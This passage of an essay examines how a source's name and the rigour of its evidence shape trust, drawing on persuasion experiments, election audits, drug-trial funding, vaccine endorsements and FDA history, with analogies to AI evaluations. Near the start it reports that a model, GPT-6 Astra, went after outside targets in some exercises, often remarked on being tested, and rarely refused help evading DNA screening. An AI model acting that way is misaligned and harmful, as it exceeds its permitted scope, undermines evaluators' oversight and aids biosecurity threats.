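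The researchers told some participants that only a few people were taking part, that their opinions would matter a lot and that the product would be sold in their area. They told the others the opposite. This second group had little reason to think hard, and they followed the source and ignored the quality of the arguments.

Motivated participants responded to the arguments when these were clearly strong or clearly weak. The source also had an effect if its credibility matched the strength of the arguments, but not if the two conflicted, as when *Consumer Reports* gave weak arguments.

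When the arguments were mixed, the source influenced even motivated participants. They thought more favourably about the same description when it carried the *Consumer Reports* name, and the source also affected their opinion of the product directly. *Biased Systematic Processing* (2016) reports a similar result from an experiment with 183 students, in which a favoured politician's name biased how politically interested readers processed a message.

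Many AI evaluation results look ambiguous in this sense. GPT-6 Astra did well on OpenAI's honeypot test but went after outside targets in some of AISI's exercises, and its frequent remarks about being tested make even its good results hard to interpret. A precise figure can also be ambiguous when readers don't know what would count as good. Astra's rate of serious misbehaviour in coding tasks, well under 0.1%, could seem reassuringly low, or alarmingly high for a product that handles millions of tasks.

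Other results are much clearer. An early version of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused to help evade DNA screening, and it is hard to see how any tester's name could make that reassuring. If the answering-machine result carries over to AI, the evaluator's name should influence careful readers most when a system card's results are mixed. This is an inference from a study that involved a much simpler product and a much shorter text.

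People can reasonably read mixed evidence more charitably when it comes from *Consumer Reports*, because a magazine that tests products is less likely than a shop to have left out the worst findings. But motivated participants may have counted the source twice, once when interpreting the arguments and again when forming their opinion. The experiment cannot show whether the combined effect was too large, because nobody knows how much the source should have influenced them.

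People who lack motivation can also overlook differences in rigour. Chaiken and Ledgerwood describe an experiment by Darke and colleagues in which students learned that 80% of their fellow students supported or opposed a new exam policy. The figure came from a poll of either ten students or 1,000. Students the policy would affect gave more weight to the larger poll, while the others were equally persuaded by both.

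### The size of the average effect

Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel (2010), in *The Effects of Source Credibility*, combined 53 sets of data on 4,502 people. Immediately after a message, people who believed it came from a credible source were more persuaded than those who did not, by 0.35 to 0.42 standard deviations depending on the statistical method. This means the average person in the credible-source group was more persuaded than about 65% of the other group, compared with 50% if the source made no difference. About two weeks later, the effect had fallen to between 0.21 and 0.23 standard deviations, and the 65% to roughly 58%.

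The immediate effect was largest, at 0.75, when people knew little about a topic and probably had no opinion on it yet, but it then fell to 0.35. The immediate effect was only 0.33 when people knew similarly little but already had an opinion. Many people presumably have no opinion of a newly released AI model, so a respected evaluator's name might affect them strongly at first. People with settled views about AI or the company may be harder to sway.

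The effect can last longer when people are reminded of the source. In an experiment by Kelman and Hovland, which Kumkale and colleagues include, the source effect had dropped from 0.35 to 0.02 after three weeks, but it was 0.75 among participants whom the researchers reminded of the source. An evaluator's name may therefore matter for much longer if news stories keep repeating it alongside the claim.

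These averages probably exaggerate the effect of changing the evaluator on a typical safety claim. Kumkale and colleagues excluded experiments in which participants noticed no difference in credibility, and many of the experiments they kept compared a highly respected source with a clearly dubious one. *The Persuasiveness of Source Credibility* (Pornpitakpan, 2004) reviewed five decades of research and found that credible sources usually persuade more, but that under some conditions high credibility makes a source less persuasive.

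The averages also give little information about rigour. An exception is a pair of 1966 experiments in which McCroskey tested messages on two political topics with and without evidence. The source effects that Kumkale and colleagues list from these experiments average about 0.2 with evidence and 0.35 without. One would expect this pattern if evidence partly replaces trust in the source, but the difference is small enough to be chance, and most of it comes from one topic in one experiment.

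### What voters want from an election audit

After many US elections, officials recount a sample of the ballots to check the original count. Like an AI evaluation, this audit checks a claim that most people cannot verify themselves. In a working draft, *What Effect do Audits Have on Voter Confidence?*, Jaffe, Loffredo and colleagues (2023) report several experiments with 2,000 Americans. They conclude that what an audit finds matters much less to voter confidence than how it is done, unless it finds very large errors.

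In one experiment, respondents read that a Democrat had won a presidential race. Adding that audits had not changed the outcome made no detectable difference to their confidence that the right candidate had won. Adding that one state's audit had found a discrepancy of 0.02%, or even 1%, raised that confidence slightly. A specific figure, even a mildly unfavourable one, did more than a general statement that audits had been done. The effect did not extend to confidence that the election was secure or that officials had counted votes as intended. *Visual Audit Summaries Boost Election Confidence* reports a more positive result from graphics based on a real audit, which raised confidence whether they showed the process, the results or both.

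Large errors did lower confidence. Jaffe and colleagues asked about an election won by 1,000 votes in which an audit differed from the original count by 10, 100 or 500 votes. A difference of 500 lowered confidence three times as much as a difference of 100 did, both compared with a difference of 10.

In the largest experiment, a conjoint, each respondent chose three times between two counties, picking the one whose election result they trusted more. The researchers capped the discrepancy found by the audit at 100 ballots because real audits almost never find more. Baltz, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) later confirmed in *Audits of the 2020 American election show an accurate vote count* that the 2020 count was accurate.

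Jaffe and colleagues say that who conducts an audit and how officials announce its results both matter more than the number of errors. This claim combines the auditor's identity with visible procedure, but their detailed results separate the two. The figures below show how many percentage points each change added to the probability that respondents chose a county.

| Change in the audit | All | Republicans | Democrats |
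|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Results posted publicly, not withheld | +21.9 | +22.6 | +24.1 |
| 10% of ballots checked, not 1% | +15.0 | +18.4 | +12.2 |
| Outside contractor, not local officials | +3.4 | +11.9 | −4.9 |
| State officials, not local officials | +2.1 | +0.5 | +2.2 |
| 100 discrepancies found, not zero | +0.9 | +7.4 | −3.8 |

Local officials usually run the election themselves, so replacing them with an outside contractor resembles a move from first-party to third-party evaluation. On average, this change had very little effect. Checking more ballots had over four times the effect of using a contractor. It is the closest equivalent to rigour here, because a larger sample is more likely to reveal a problem. Publishing the results, a basic form of evidence transparency, had more than six times the effect of using a contractor.

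Republicans preferred the contractor and Democrats preferred local officials, so the two effects largely cancelled out in the average. Jaffe and colleagues attribute this split to reviews of the 2020 vote in Arizona and Wisconsin, where Republican politicians hired outsiders whose work Democrats attacked as partisan. Among Republicans, using the contractor had about two-thirds as much effect as checking ten times as many ballots. An outside evaluator may therefore gain credibility with one group while losing it with another.

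Republicans were also more likely to trust a county where the audit had found 100 discrepancies than one where it had found none. They may have seen an audit that reported errors as more honest, much as people tend to believe statements that go against the speaker's interest. But the study included many comparisons, so this result could be due to chance.

The auditor options were generic rather than well-known organisations with strong reputations, so the experiment provides little evidence about how much a famous name would add. The researchers also showed respondents the share of ballots checked. When they asked how many ballots audits usually cover, the most common answer was "I don't know", so in a real election many voters would have less information about rigour to weigh against the auditor's identity.

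## Do doctors and patients judge a drug by its trials or by who stands behind it?

Doctors considering a new drug are better placed to judge the evidence than voters reading about an election audit, because they can usually find a published account of how researchers ran the trial and have some training in assessing one. They also have good reason to ask who paid for the trial. Industry funds an estimated 70% of clinical trials, according to Oostrom's *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (2024).

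### Rigour against funding

In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), Kesselheim and colleagues ran a factorial experiment on this question. They invited 503 US internists (specialists in adult medicine), and 269 responded. Science-Based Medicine's *News flash doctors aren't all compliant pharma drones* quotes much of their method. The researchers invented three drugs: lampytinib for abnormal cholesterol, bondaglutaraz for diabetes and provasinab for angina (chest pain from heart disease). They then wrote abstracts, because internists report that they often read only the abstract of a paper.

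Each drug had three trials, one each of high, medium and low rigour. The trials differed in features such as sample size, length of follow-up and blinding (keeping people from knowing who is getting which treatment). In every abstract the drug worked, and by a similar amount. Each trial's abstract came in three versions, making 27 in all. One named the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, as the funder, one named a large drug company, and one mentioned no funder. Each doctor read three abstracts, which together covered every level of rigour and every kind of disclosure.

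The table gives odds ratios for the doctors' willingness to prescribe the drug. It inverts some of the published ratios so that every change is one the doctors preferred.

| Change in the abstract | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| High rigour, not medium | 3.07 | 2.18–4.32 |
| Medium rigour, not low | 1.56 | 1.12–2.17 |
| NIH funding, not company funding | 1.92 | 1.41–2.70 |
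| No funder mentioned, not company funding | 1.47 | 1.06–2.04 |

An odds ratio of 1.92 means that if 60% of doctors would prescribe a drug after an NIH-funded trial, about 44% would prescribe it after the same trial with company funding, so NIH funding would not double the number willing to prescribe.

Rigour mattered more than the funder across its whole range. Moving from low to high rigour multiplied the odds by about 4.8, while replacing the company with the NIH multiplied them by 1.92. But the step from low to medium rigour had a slightly smaller effect than that change of funder. Naming the company lowered the odds by about the same factor at every level of rigour, so multiplying the ratios gives a reasonable estimate of how combinations compare. By this estimate, a high-rigour company trial has 1.6 times the odds of a medium-rigour NIH trial. A medium-rigour company trial has slightly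 lower odds than a low-rigour NIH trial, although that difference is well within the margin of error.

The doctors' ratings of rigour closely followed the real differences between trials, but company funding lowered the odds of a high rating by 37% compared with an abstract that mentioned no funder. It also lowered the odds of confidence in the results by 29%. Hovland and Weiss's students had likewise found the same facts less convincing from a distrusted source. Doctors may have assumed that a company trial had weaknesses the abstract left out, which would explain part of the funder's effect.

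The company label also disclosed that the lead author had a financial involvement in the company, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two disclosures. The researchers kept much of the drugs' other backing constant by asking doctors to assume that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whose approval carries great weight in medicine, had approved every drug, and that academics at established universities had written every abstract for a leading journal. Doctors still discounted company trials despite this backing.

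### The editor and the sceptics

Kesselheim and colleagues worried about their result because they thought that rigour should be "a primary determinant" of a trial's credibility and that too much scepticism could keep good findings out of practice. Their example was a large, well-designed trial of a new use for a common class of drugs. Many readers of the journal that published it thought the trial did not justify changing treatment, and cited its industry funding as a key reason.

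Jeffrey Drazen, editor-in-chief of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which published the experiment, argued in an editorial called *Believe the Data* that readers should judge a trial by its design, the quality of its data and analysis, and the fairness of its reporting, and ideally not by its funding. Drazen wrote that patients take risks to produce the data and that "we owe them the courtesy of believing the data".

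*Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), a reply on CardioExchange, NEJM's site for cardiologists, agrees that the full study report matters most but argues that neither an abstract nor an eight-page article can show all the decisions that go into a trial. A company might leave a negative study unpublished, omit side effects, replace the planned outcome with one that looks better, or compare its drug with a weak competitor. The trial would still be large, randomised and blinded, so it would look rigorous at first glance.

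Brody (2012), in *NEJM: Overly Defensive, or Just Naive?*, makes a similar point with research on the flu drug Tamiflu. A reader might have to go through 8,500 pages of data to find out what was misleading about a seven-page article. Brody also notes that Drazen's own criteria include fair reporting, which readers cannot judge without the raw data. This is a serious problem for Drazen's position, because readers who cannot check whether a report is fair have to estimate it, and the funder is an obvious clue.

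The sceptics still needed to show that a trial's funding is a good clue to its reliability. The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* accepts that discounting company trials may be rational, but says that a list of scandals does not prove that company trials are more biased overall, let alone by how much. Science-Based Medicine adds that NIH funding does not guarantee good science, and that several studies have found the methods of company trials to be at least as good as those of other trials.

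### What a sponsor's name predicts

The best overall figures come from *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Cochrane, an organisation that collects and combines medical evidence. The review covers 75 papers comparing industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The industry-sponsored studies reported favourable effectiveness results 1.27 times as often and reached favourable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often. The reviewers rated the evidence for the first figure as moderate in quality and for the second as low. The data on harms were too limited to support a conclusion.

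Standard checks of rigour did not explain the gap. Industry-sponsored studies did about as well as the others on randomisation and follow-up, and better on blinding, so a doctor who graded trials by these checks alone would miss the bias.

If industry-sponsored studies would otherwise have succeeded as often as the rest, sponsorship would account for about a fifth of their favourable results (0.27 out of every 1.27). But Oostrom finds that companies also pick better drugs to test and weaker ones to test them against.

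Oostrom avoids this problem by comparing trials that tested the same psychiatric drugs against each other but had different funders. Wyeth, which made the antidepressant Effexor, was the sole funder of 14 trials comparing it with Prozac, and Effexor did better in 12 of them. It did better in only one of the three trials with other funding. Across all the drugs, a drug looked 49% more effective when its manufacturer sponsored the trial.

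Every trial in Oostrom's data was randomised and double-blind, and differences in length, dosage and patients explained little of the effect. Most of it arose because trials with results favourable to the sponsor's drug were more likely to be published. Readers cannot detect this from a single paper, however good, because the missing information is in other trials. An AI lab that ran many tests and reported only the reassuring results would create the same problem for readers of its system card.

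The sponsor's advantage shrank after 2005, when leading medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials in advance. Other practices changed around the same time, so registration may not be the only cause. Still, the change suggests that how much doctors should discount a trial with a company's name on it depends on what the rules let the company hide. Kesselheim and colleagues recommended open protocols and data, and a joint group from journals and drug companies made similar proposals that year, listed in American Medical News (2012).

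*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* examines 409 industry-sponsored trials. A full protocol was available for 359 of them, but data were available to others for only five. Readers could therefore often check a trial's plan but mostly had to trust the sponsor's account of what happened. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the trials funded by industry alone and in 80% of those with mixed funding.

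### Doctors who ignored the funder

Two European experiments found no clear penalty for company funding. In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019) gave 395 Dutch psychiatrists one abstract each about an invented antipsychotic, vinquerine. On a ten-point scale, the psychiatrists rated the abstracts' credibility at 4.64 when company funding was disclosed and 4.76 when it was not, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

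The same psychiatrists gave an average agreement score of 8.0 out of 10 to the statement that a drug company can influence study results, and 6.9 to the statement that company funding harms the validity of research. Those who agreed most strongly were no more likely to doubt the company's abstract.

The psychiatrists did doubt good news. They rated credibility at 5.10 on average when vinquerine was only as effective as an existing drug and had important side effects, but at 4.29 when it beat the existing drug. This gap was about the same whoever had paid, so the company got no extra credit for a result that went against its interest.

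In *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014) had 354 French general practitioners each read one abstract from a set of 75 real company-funded trials. Each abstract named the funder, named the funder and listed the authors' financial ties, or mentioned neither. On a scale from 0 to 10, naming only the funder raised confidence by 0.2 points, while including the ties as well lowered it by 0.4. Neither change was statistically significant.

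These results conflict with the American ones less than they appear to. The French researchers designed their study to detect a difference of half a standard deviation. By a common conversion, Kesselheim's odds ratio of 0.71 for confidence in the results corresponds to about 0.19 standard deviations, which the French study could easily have missed. The Dutch study does not rule out such a penalty either, since it would be a little over a third of a point on the Dutch scale and the confidence interval runs up to 0.47 points.

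Both European studies also compared company funding with no stated funder. Doctors who see no funder may assume that a company paid, particularly for a new drug, and would then learn little from the disclosure. Kesselheim's largest effect came from comparing a company with the NIH, whereas neither European study included a public funder.

The American doctors also saw three abstracts with three different disclosures, which would have made the funding hard to overlook. According to the CardioExchange reply, these doctors knew the study was about funding, although the invitation described it only as research into prescribing decisions. If they knew or guessed, some may have answered as they thought a careful doctor should. The French doctors did not know that the researchers were comparing different disclosures.

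The Dutch abstract also had visible flaws, including a four-week follow-up and no blinding, so its readers may have had enough to criticise without considering the funder. This can't be the whole explanation, because the American doctors penalised company funding even in low-rigour trials. All three experiments are consistent with a modest penalty that grows when doctors notice the funder or can compare a company funder with a public one.

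### What people want from a vaccine

Patients seldom read trial abstracts, but they hear how well a treatment works and who recommends it. *Factors Associated With US Adults' Likelihood of Accepting COVID-19 Vaccination* (Kreps, Prasad and colleagues, 2020) reports a conjoint experiment with 1,971 US adults, run in July 2020, before any COVID-19 vaccine was available to the American public. Participants saw five pairs of hypothetical vaccines, chose one or neither from each pair, and rated how likely they would be to take each vaccine on its own. The figures show how much each change to a vaccine added to the probability of a favourable answer.

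| Change in the vaccine | Chosen from the pair | Likely to take it |
|---|---:|---:|
| 70% effective, not 50% | +0.07 | +0.05 |
| 90% effective, not 50% | +0.16 | +0.09 |
| Severe side effects in 1 in 1,000,000, not 1 in 10,000 | +0.07 | +0.04 |
| Recommended by the CDC, not Donald Trump | +0.09 | +0.07 |
| Recommended by the WHO, not Donald Trump | +0.06 | +0.05 |
| Emergency authorisation, not full FDA approval | −0.03 | −0.02 |
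| Developed in China, not the United States | −0.13 | −0.10 |

Kreps and colleagues call efficacy the most important attribute of a vaccine, which is true when people choose between pairs of vaccines and efficacy ranges from 50% to 90%. If the best vaccine had been only 70% effective, a recommendation from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) instead of Trump would have mattered more than efficacy, and Chinese origin would have mattered nearly twice as much as efficacy.

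How people were asked also changed which factor mattered more. When they judged vaccines individually, Chinese origin counted against a vaccine slightly more than a 40-point rise in efficacy, from 50% to 90%, counted in its favour. Comparing vaccines side by side probably draws attention to numbers, because 90% looks better next to 50% than it does alone.

People responded weakly to safety figures. Making severe side effects (hospitalisation or death) a hundred times rarer had less effect than replacing Trump with the CDC as the endorser. Both risks are small, and many people may have seen little difference between them.

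The effect of identity also depends on which names are compared. Replacing the CDC with the WHO, another expert body, changed the probability of choosing a vaccine by only about 0.03. *Public attitudes toward COVID-19 vaccination* (Kreps, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2021), a later conjoint study with 1,096 adults, found no difference between Pfizer, Moderna, AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson as manufacturers, while 90% efficacy added 0.20. A researcher who tested only those four names could have concluded that identity does not matter, even though the difference between China and the United States was large.

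None of this directly measures the effect of rigour. Efficacy is a trial's result, and a poor trial can produce a figure of 90% as easily as a good one. Participants also had to take the figure as given, whereas real patients need to trust whoever reports it. The type of FDA authorisation is a better proxy for rigour, because the agency stays the same while the amount of scrutiny varies. The effect of emergency authorisation was −0.03 in the first survey and −0.07 in the second. People evidently cared how thorough the review was, but in the first survey they cared more about who recommended the vaccine.

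### When a well-known name backfires

The CDC's advantage over Trump could mean that the CDC attracted people or that Trump put them off. *Endorsements vs. information* (Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) can separate the two because it also includes a vaccine with no endorser. Its ten experiments, on vaccines and masks, had 85,191 respondents in total.

In October 2020, researchers told 14,946 people about a free vaccine with mild side effects and at least a year of protection. About 65% of those who saw no endorser said they were likely to get it. Trump's endorsement lowered that share by 9.2 percentage points, while an endorsement from Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease expert, "and other scientific sources" raised it by only 5.5 points. When Trump and Fauci both endorsed the vaccine, the share was 3.5 points lower than with no endorser, a difference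 that could be due to chance.

Other endorsers made less difference. Baxter-King and colleagues' *Online Appendix for Endorsements vs. Information* (2025) gives increases of 2.4 points for the person's own doctor, 3.3 for their health insurer and 3.9 for their pharmacy, none of them statistically significant. People may already have assumed that their doctor would approve of a vaccine with those properties, in which case the endorsement would have added little.

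The average effect of Trump's endorsement also hides a wide split between the parties. His endorsement lowered intentions by 27 points among strong Democrats and raised them by 15 among strong Republicans, much as outside contractors divided the parties in the election audits. Fauci's effect did not differ clearly by party.

By spring 2021, vaccines were in use, and the researchers surveyed only people who had not had one. Among these 7,249 people, Joe Biden's endorsement lowered intentions to get vaccinated by 9.7 points and Barack Obama's by 10.9. Fauci's effect was now slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero. People who were keen on the vaccine had already started getting it, so the change may reflect who was still unvaccinated more than any loss of trust in Fauci.

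Other studies of political endorsements have had mixed results. Gadarian, Goodman and Pepinsky (2021), in *Partisan endorsement experiments do not affect mass opinion on COVID-19*, found no significant effects in March 2020, when views of the pandemic had not yet divided so sharply by party. Northwestern University's *Want to vaccinate more Americans?* (2021) describes a survey of nearly 1,500 Republicans a year later, which found that endorsements by leading Republicans could raise vaccination among Republicans by up to 7%, while messages from Democrats risked putting them off.

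Baxter-King and colleagues conclude that facts and official guidance are safer than endorsements, because they move both parties in the same direction when they work at all. But their guidance experiments also tested the effect of the CDC's name. In June 2021, they asked 30,857 people about wearing masks indoors and, for half of them, added "Following CDC recommendations" to one of the answers. Support for that answer rose by 6.0 points from 23.7%, with no difference by party, although the label contained no evidence about masks. In a second experiment that September, after the CDC had changed its advice, the same label added only 1.5 points to an answer that 68% already supported. Some people may have been agreeing to follow the rules without believing the CDC was right, but a public agency's name could evidently persuade people in both parties when politicians' names often could not.

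## How did the drug regulator's approval come to be trusted, and when does it fail to persuade?

The CDC's name could shift opinion on masks even when no evidence was given. FDA approval has a similar effect in medicine. Historians have documented how the agency came to be trusted, and for most of that history people had good reason to treat its approval as a sign of rigorous testing.

### How the FDA built its name

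The FDA dates from 1906, and for three decades it mainly policed mislabelled and adulterated products already on sale. In 1937, a poisonous medicine called elixir sulfanilamide killed over 100 people. Congress responded the next year by giving the agency authority to review the safety of new drugs before companies could sell them.

The FDA's fame came from thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects in other countries. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, had declined to approve it for the American market. According to a former FDA employee writing in Asterisk magazine, a Senate subcommittee leaked the story to the *Washington Post* in July 1962, while a drug bill was struggling in Congress. The *Post* called Kelsey a heroine, President Kennedy gave her a medal in August, and Congress passed the bill in October. The FDA's reputation therefore came partly from well-timed publicity,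 but Kelsey had made the right decision before the publicity began.

The 1962 law required companies to show that a drug worked, using "adequate and well-controlled investigations". A controlled trial compares patients who take the drug with similar patients who do not. The FDA then decided what the requirement meant in practice, including the phases of testing and what counted as effectiveness.

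In *Reputation and Power*, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter (2007) stresses that the FDA can keep a drug off the market, whereas most regulators can act only once a product is on sale. He argues that this power supports the agency's reputation, which in turn increases its power.

The veto and the trial requirement tied the FDA's identity to rigour by law. A doctor who hears that the FDA has approved a new drug can infer that somebody tested it in patients and that agency staff reviewed the results, because the company could not legally sell it otherwise. Much of the public knows little about this procedure. In *Peering into gearworks of FDA* (Harvard Gazette, 2010), Carpenter said the public finds the FDA's reputation compelling because people believe the agency has kept them safe and generally "gets it right".

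### Checking the company's analysis

FDA reviewers can also re-analyse a company's original trial data, as they did with the flu drug Relenza. *Why European and United States drug regulators are not speaking with one voice* (Mulinari and Davis, 2017) compares the FDA's review with that of the Swedish regulator, which assessed the drug for the European Union.

The manufacturer submitted three large trials of Relenza. Patients on the drug recovered 1.5 days sooner than those on placebo in the southern hemisphere and 2.5 days sooner in Europe. In North America, where the trial was largest, they recovered only half a day sooner, which could easily have been chance. Among patients who definitely had flu, the North American difference was one day, and the company argued that this was close to statistical significance (*p* = 0.078). An FDA statistician tried other tests and outcome measures, and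 the trend disappeared in most of them.

The Swedish reviewers relied on summaries the company had compiled, and reached a more favourable view. The American and European labels still differ on complications such as pneumonia. The American label reports no consistent effect, while the European label has reported a significant reduction since 2001, based on pooled trials.

Mulinari and Davis attribute the FDA's caution to its deeper review. The FDA may still have been wrong about complications, which were less common with Relenza in all three trials, so there was some reason to pool the results. But its reviewers could test the company's choice of analysis themselves. The European Medicines Agency has since announced a two-year pilot to see whether reviewing patient-level data would improve its own evaluations, according to Pink Sheet's *EMA To See If Reviewing Patient-Level Data Can Speed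 Up Drug Evaluations*.

A short article can leave out a lot about a trial, so this kind of review partly addresses the concerns of doctors who distrusted company trials. Researchers quoted by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, describe a pattern in which a trial meets its main goal but the FDA's analysis of the underlying data finds serious risks or flaws in the method.

However, the amount of evidence behind FDA approval varies. Another RAPS article reports on 185 first-in-class drugs (the first of their kind). Of these, 58.9% had a single pivotal trial, and 32.9% had trials that used a surrogate measure, such as a scan or blood test meant to predict whether patients will benefit.

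The agency's reputation has also changed separately from its performance. According to the Asterisk article, 61% of Americans thought the FDA did a good or excellent job of ensuring drugs were safe and effective in 2000, but only 36% did in 2006. In between, the agency had been slow to act on evidence that the painkiller Vioxx caused heart attacks. The article's author, a former FDA employee, nevertheless thinks the modern agency was far better than the admired one of the 1970s, with more staff, faster reviews and clearer guidance. That judgment may be generous, but the staffing and review speed are documented.

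### Aducanumab

Aducanumab, sold as Aduhelm, is an antibody that clears amyloid plaque, a protein deposit found in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Its maker, Biogen, stopped two large trials in March 2019 after an interim analysis predicted failure. Six months later, the company announced that one of them, EMERGE, had succeeded. *Lessons Learned from Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer's Disease* (Heidebrink and Paulson, 2024) reports that in EMERGE, patients on the high dose worsened by 1.35 points on an 18-point scale of impairment and those on placebo by 1.74, a 22% slower decline. The other trial, ENGAGE, found no significant benefit.

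The FDA's reviewers disagreed about these data. Alzforum's *Aducanumab Still Needs to Prove Itself, Researchers Say* calls the statistical review critical and the neurology review glowing. On 6 November 2020, the agency put four questions to a committee of outside experts. The table combines the votes reported in Pharmacy Times' *FDA Committee Does Not Recommend Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer Disease* and Alzheimer Europe's *FDA Advisory Committee does not recommend approval of Aducanumab*.

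| Question to the committee | Yes | No | Uncertain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Is EMERGE alone strong evidence that the drug works? | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Does an earlier, smaller trial support that conclusion? | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Is there strong evidence of an effect on the disease's biology? | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Given all the trials, can EMERGE serve as the primary evidence? | 0 | 10 | 1 |

The FDA's approval memo attributes the last result largely to the conflict between the two trials. RAPS's *Adcomm gives big thumbs down to aducanumab* reports that committee members also felt both the agency and Biogen were emphasising the favourable trial.

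*The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), a staff report for the House Committees on Oversight and Reform and on Energy and Commerce, later gave them some support. It counts at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges between the FDA and Biogen in the year from July 2019. The two had also written the advisory committee's briefing document together. An internal FDA review found nothing inappropriate in the early contacts but concluded that a joint document was the wrong approach when the agency's own offices disagreed so much.

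In April 2021, an internal FDA council responded unfavourably to ordinary approval. The agency then switched to accelerated approval, which can rest on a surrogate measure, and approved the drug on 7 June because it reduced plaque. The agency had never asked the outside committee about this route. Plaque reduction was also a questionable measure, because patients in the ENGAGE trial had lost a similar amount of plaque without clear benefit.

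Three committee members resigned within weeks. One of them, Aaron Kesselheim, who had led the experiment on doctors and research funding, called the approval "probably the worst drug approval decision in recent U.S. history". The Cleveland Clinic, Mount Sinai, Mass General Brigham, the University of Michigan and the Department of Veterans Affairs declined to offer the drug, citing concerns about safety and efficacy. *Conventional Versus New Treatment*, a review of Alzheimer's drugs, reports that European and Japanese regulators also turned it down in December 2021.

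Biogen had estimated that Aduhelm sales could peak at $18 billion a year, but it earned $3 million from the drug in 2021, enough for about 54 patient-years of treatment at the launch price of $56,000 a year. It halved the price from January 2022. Biogen had expected Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, to insure over 85% of its target patients, but on 7 April 2022 Medicare limited coverage to patients in approved studies. Bloomberg Law's *Biogen Abandons Alzheimer Drug Aduhelm After Years of Tumult* (2024) reports the company's announcement on 31 January 2024 that it would stop selling the drug. Biogen said the decision was unrelated to safety or efficacy.

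The drug's poor sales alone are weak evidence that doctors doubted the FDA, because the drug was expensive and 35% of patients on the high dose developed brain swelling, although most had no symptoms from it. Medicare's rule is more revealing because it treated two kinds of FDA approval differently. Medicare covered antibodies of this type with accelerated approval only in randomised trials or studies supported by the National Institutes of Health, but it could cover those with full approval in broader comparative studies. The FDA granted both kinds of approval, so the difference in coverage came from the standard of evidence.

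The FDA approved a similar antibody, lecanemab, in July 2023 after it met all its goals in one large trial. Its benefit was 0.45 points on the same scale, hardly more than the 0.39 in EMERGE. The case for lecanemab was stronger mainly because no second large trial contradicted the first.

The FDA's name still persuaded some people. *A review of public comments* sent to Medicare quotes one person who wrote that anything the FDA approves "has already been carefully considered", and a retired physician who was appalled by the lack of evidence. Experts could judge aducanumab themselves because the trial results, the committee's votes and the statisticians' objections were public. They rarely have as much reason to check the evidence behind an approval, and the FDA's name probably influences them more when nobody has raised concerns.

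### States and medical societies offer their own advice

In 2020, some governors feared that political pressure would rush the FDA's review of COVID-19 vaccines. New York announced its own panel of experts in September. California followed in October, and Washington, Oregon and Nevada joined its panel. The panels gave residents a second set of reviewers to trust, but ran no trials of their own. In December they endorsed the first vaccine within days of the FDA's authorisation.

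By 2025, the disagreement was about the vaccine advice itself. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, became health secretary in February and oversaw the FDA and the CDC. In September, California, Oregon, Washington and Hawaii formed the West Coast Health Alliance to issue joint vaccine recommendations, drawing on advice from national medical societies. Several north-eastern states formed a similar group.

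That December, the CDC stopped recommending the hepatitis B vaccine for every newborn. It kept the recommendation for babies whose mothers had the virus or whose mothers' infection status was unknown, and told other parents to decide with a health professional. In January 2026, the American Academy of Pediatrics, the main society of children's doctors, responded by recommending the vaccine for all newborns, as the CDC had before.

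Public confidence in the agencies fell over the same period. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked people whether they were confident that various sources provided trustworthy public health information.

| Source | September 2024 | August 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| FDA | 73% | 59% |
| CDC | 72% | 61% |
| The person's own doctor or other provider | 88% | 87% |

Strong confidence fell further, from 23% to 11% for the FDA and from 29% to 13% for the CDC. Other questions give lower figures. *Americans' opinion of the CDC hits record low* (Adkins, 2026) reports a September 2026 Gallup poll in which only 26% rated the CDC's work excellent or good, down from 66% in 2003. KFF's *Most Aren't Confident in the CDC and FDA to Make Recommendations* (2026) reports that 56% had little or no confidence in federal health agencies on childhood vaccine schedules. People can evidently think an agency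 does a mediocre job and still believe most of its information.

### Did people turn to the evidence or to another name?

Polls rarely ask whether people have read the research, but in February 2026 the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Stark Divide* (2026) asked whose recommendation they would accept if the Academy and the CDC disagreed about hepatitis B vaccination for newborns. The Academy got 42% and the CDC 11%, while 32% were unsure and 16% would accept neither. This does not separate trust in a name from agreement with the advice, since someone who had always favoured vaccinating newborns could choose the Academy because it still recommended that.

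A second question in the same poll left out the advice. It asked whom people would believe if the American Medical Association and the CDC disagreed about the safety of a vaccine, without saying which vaccine or what either had found. Of the respondents, 34% chose the Association, 15% chose the CDC, and a third were unsure. They had no evidence to weigh, so those who chose one had to rely on what they thought of the two organisations.

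People also had more confidence in career scientists at federal health agencies (67%) than in the agencies' leaders (43%). In *One Year In* (2026), from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation, 68% said that leaders' personal beliefs had influenced federal recommendations too much. Only 50% trusted the CDC's recommendations, down from 77% a year earlier, but 66% still trusted their state's health agency and 70% their local one.

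Most of those who turned elsewhere seem to have relied on another organisation's name instead. That can be reasonable, since few parents can assess vaccine trials and medical societies have members who can. If people believe that new leaders have overridden the agency's scientists, they also have reason to think that its name no longer guarantees that the old procedure was followed.

Party loyalty also played a part. The Washington Times (2025) reports that Democrats' confidence in the CDC, the FDA and the National Institutes of Health fell from 87–94% in September 2024 to 65–70% in August 2025. Republicans were the only group whose trust in the CDC rose in the Harvard poll, from 63% to 67%, according to PBS News' *Only half of U.S. adults trust the CDC's public health recommendations* (2026). The same changes at the CDC moved the two parties in opposite directions, as happens when people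 judge a source by whether it agrees with them.

### What AI institutes have and lack

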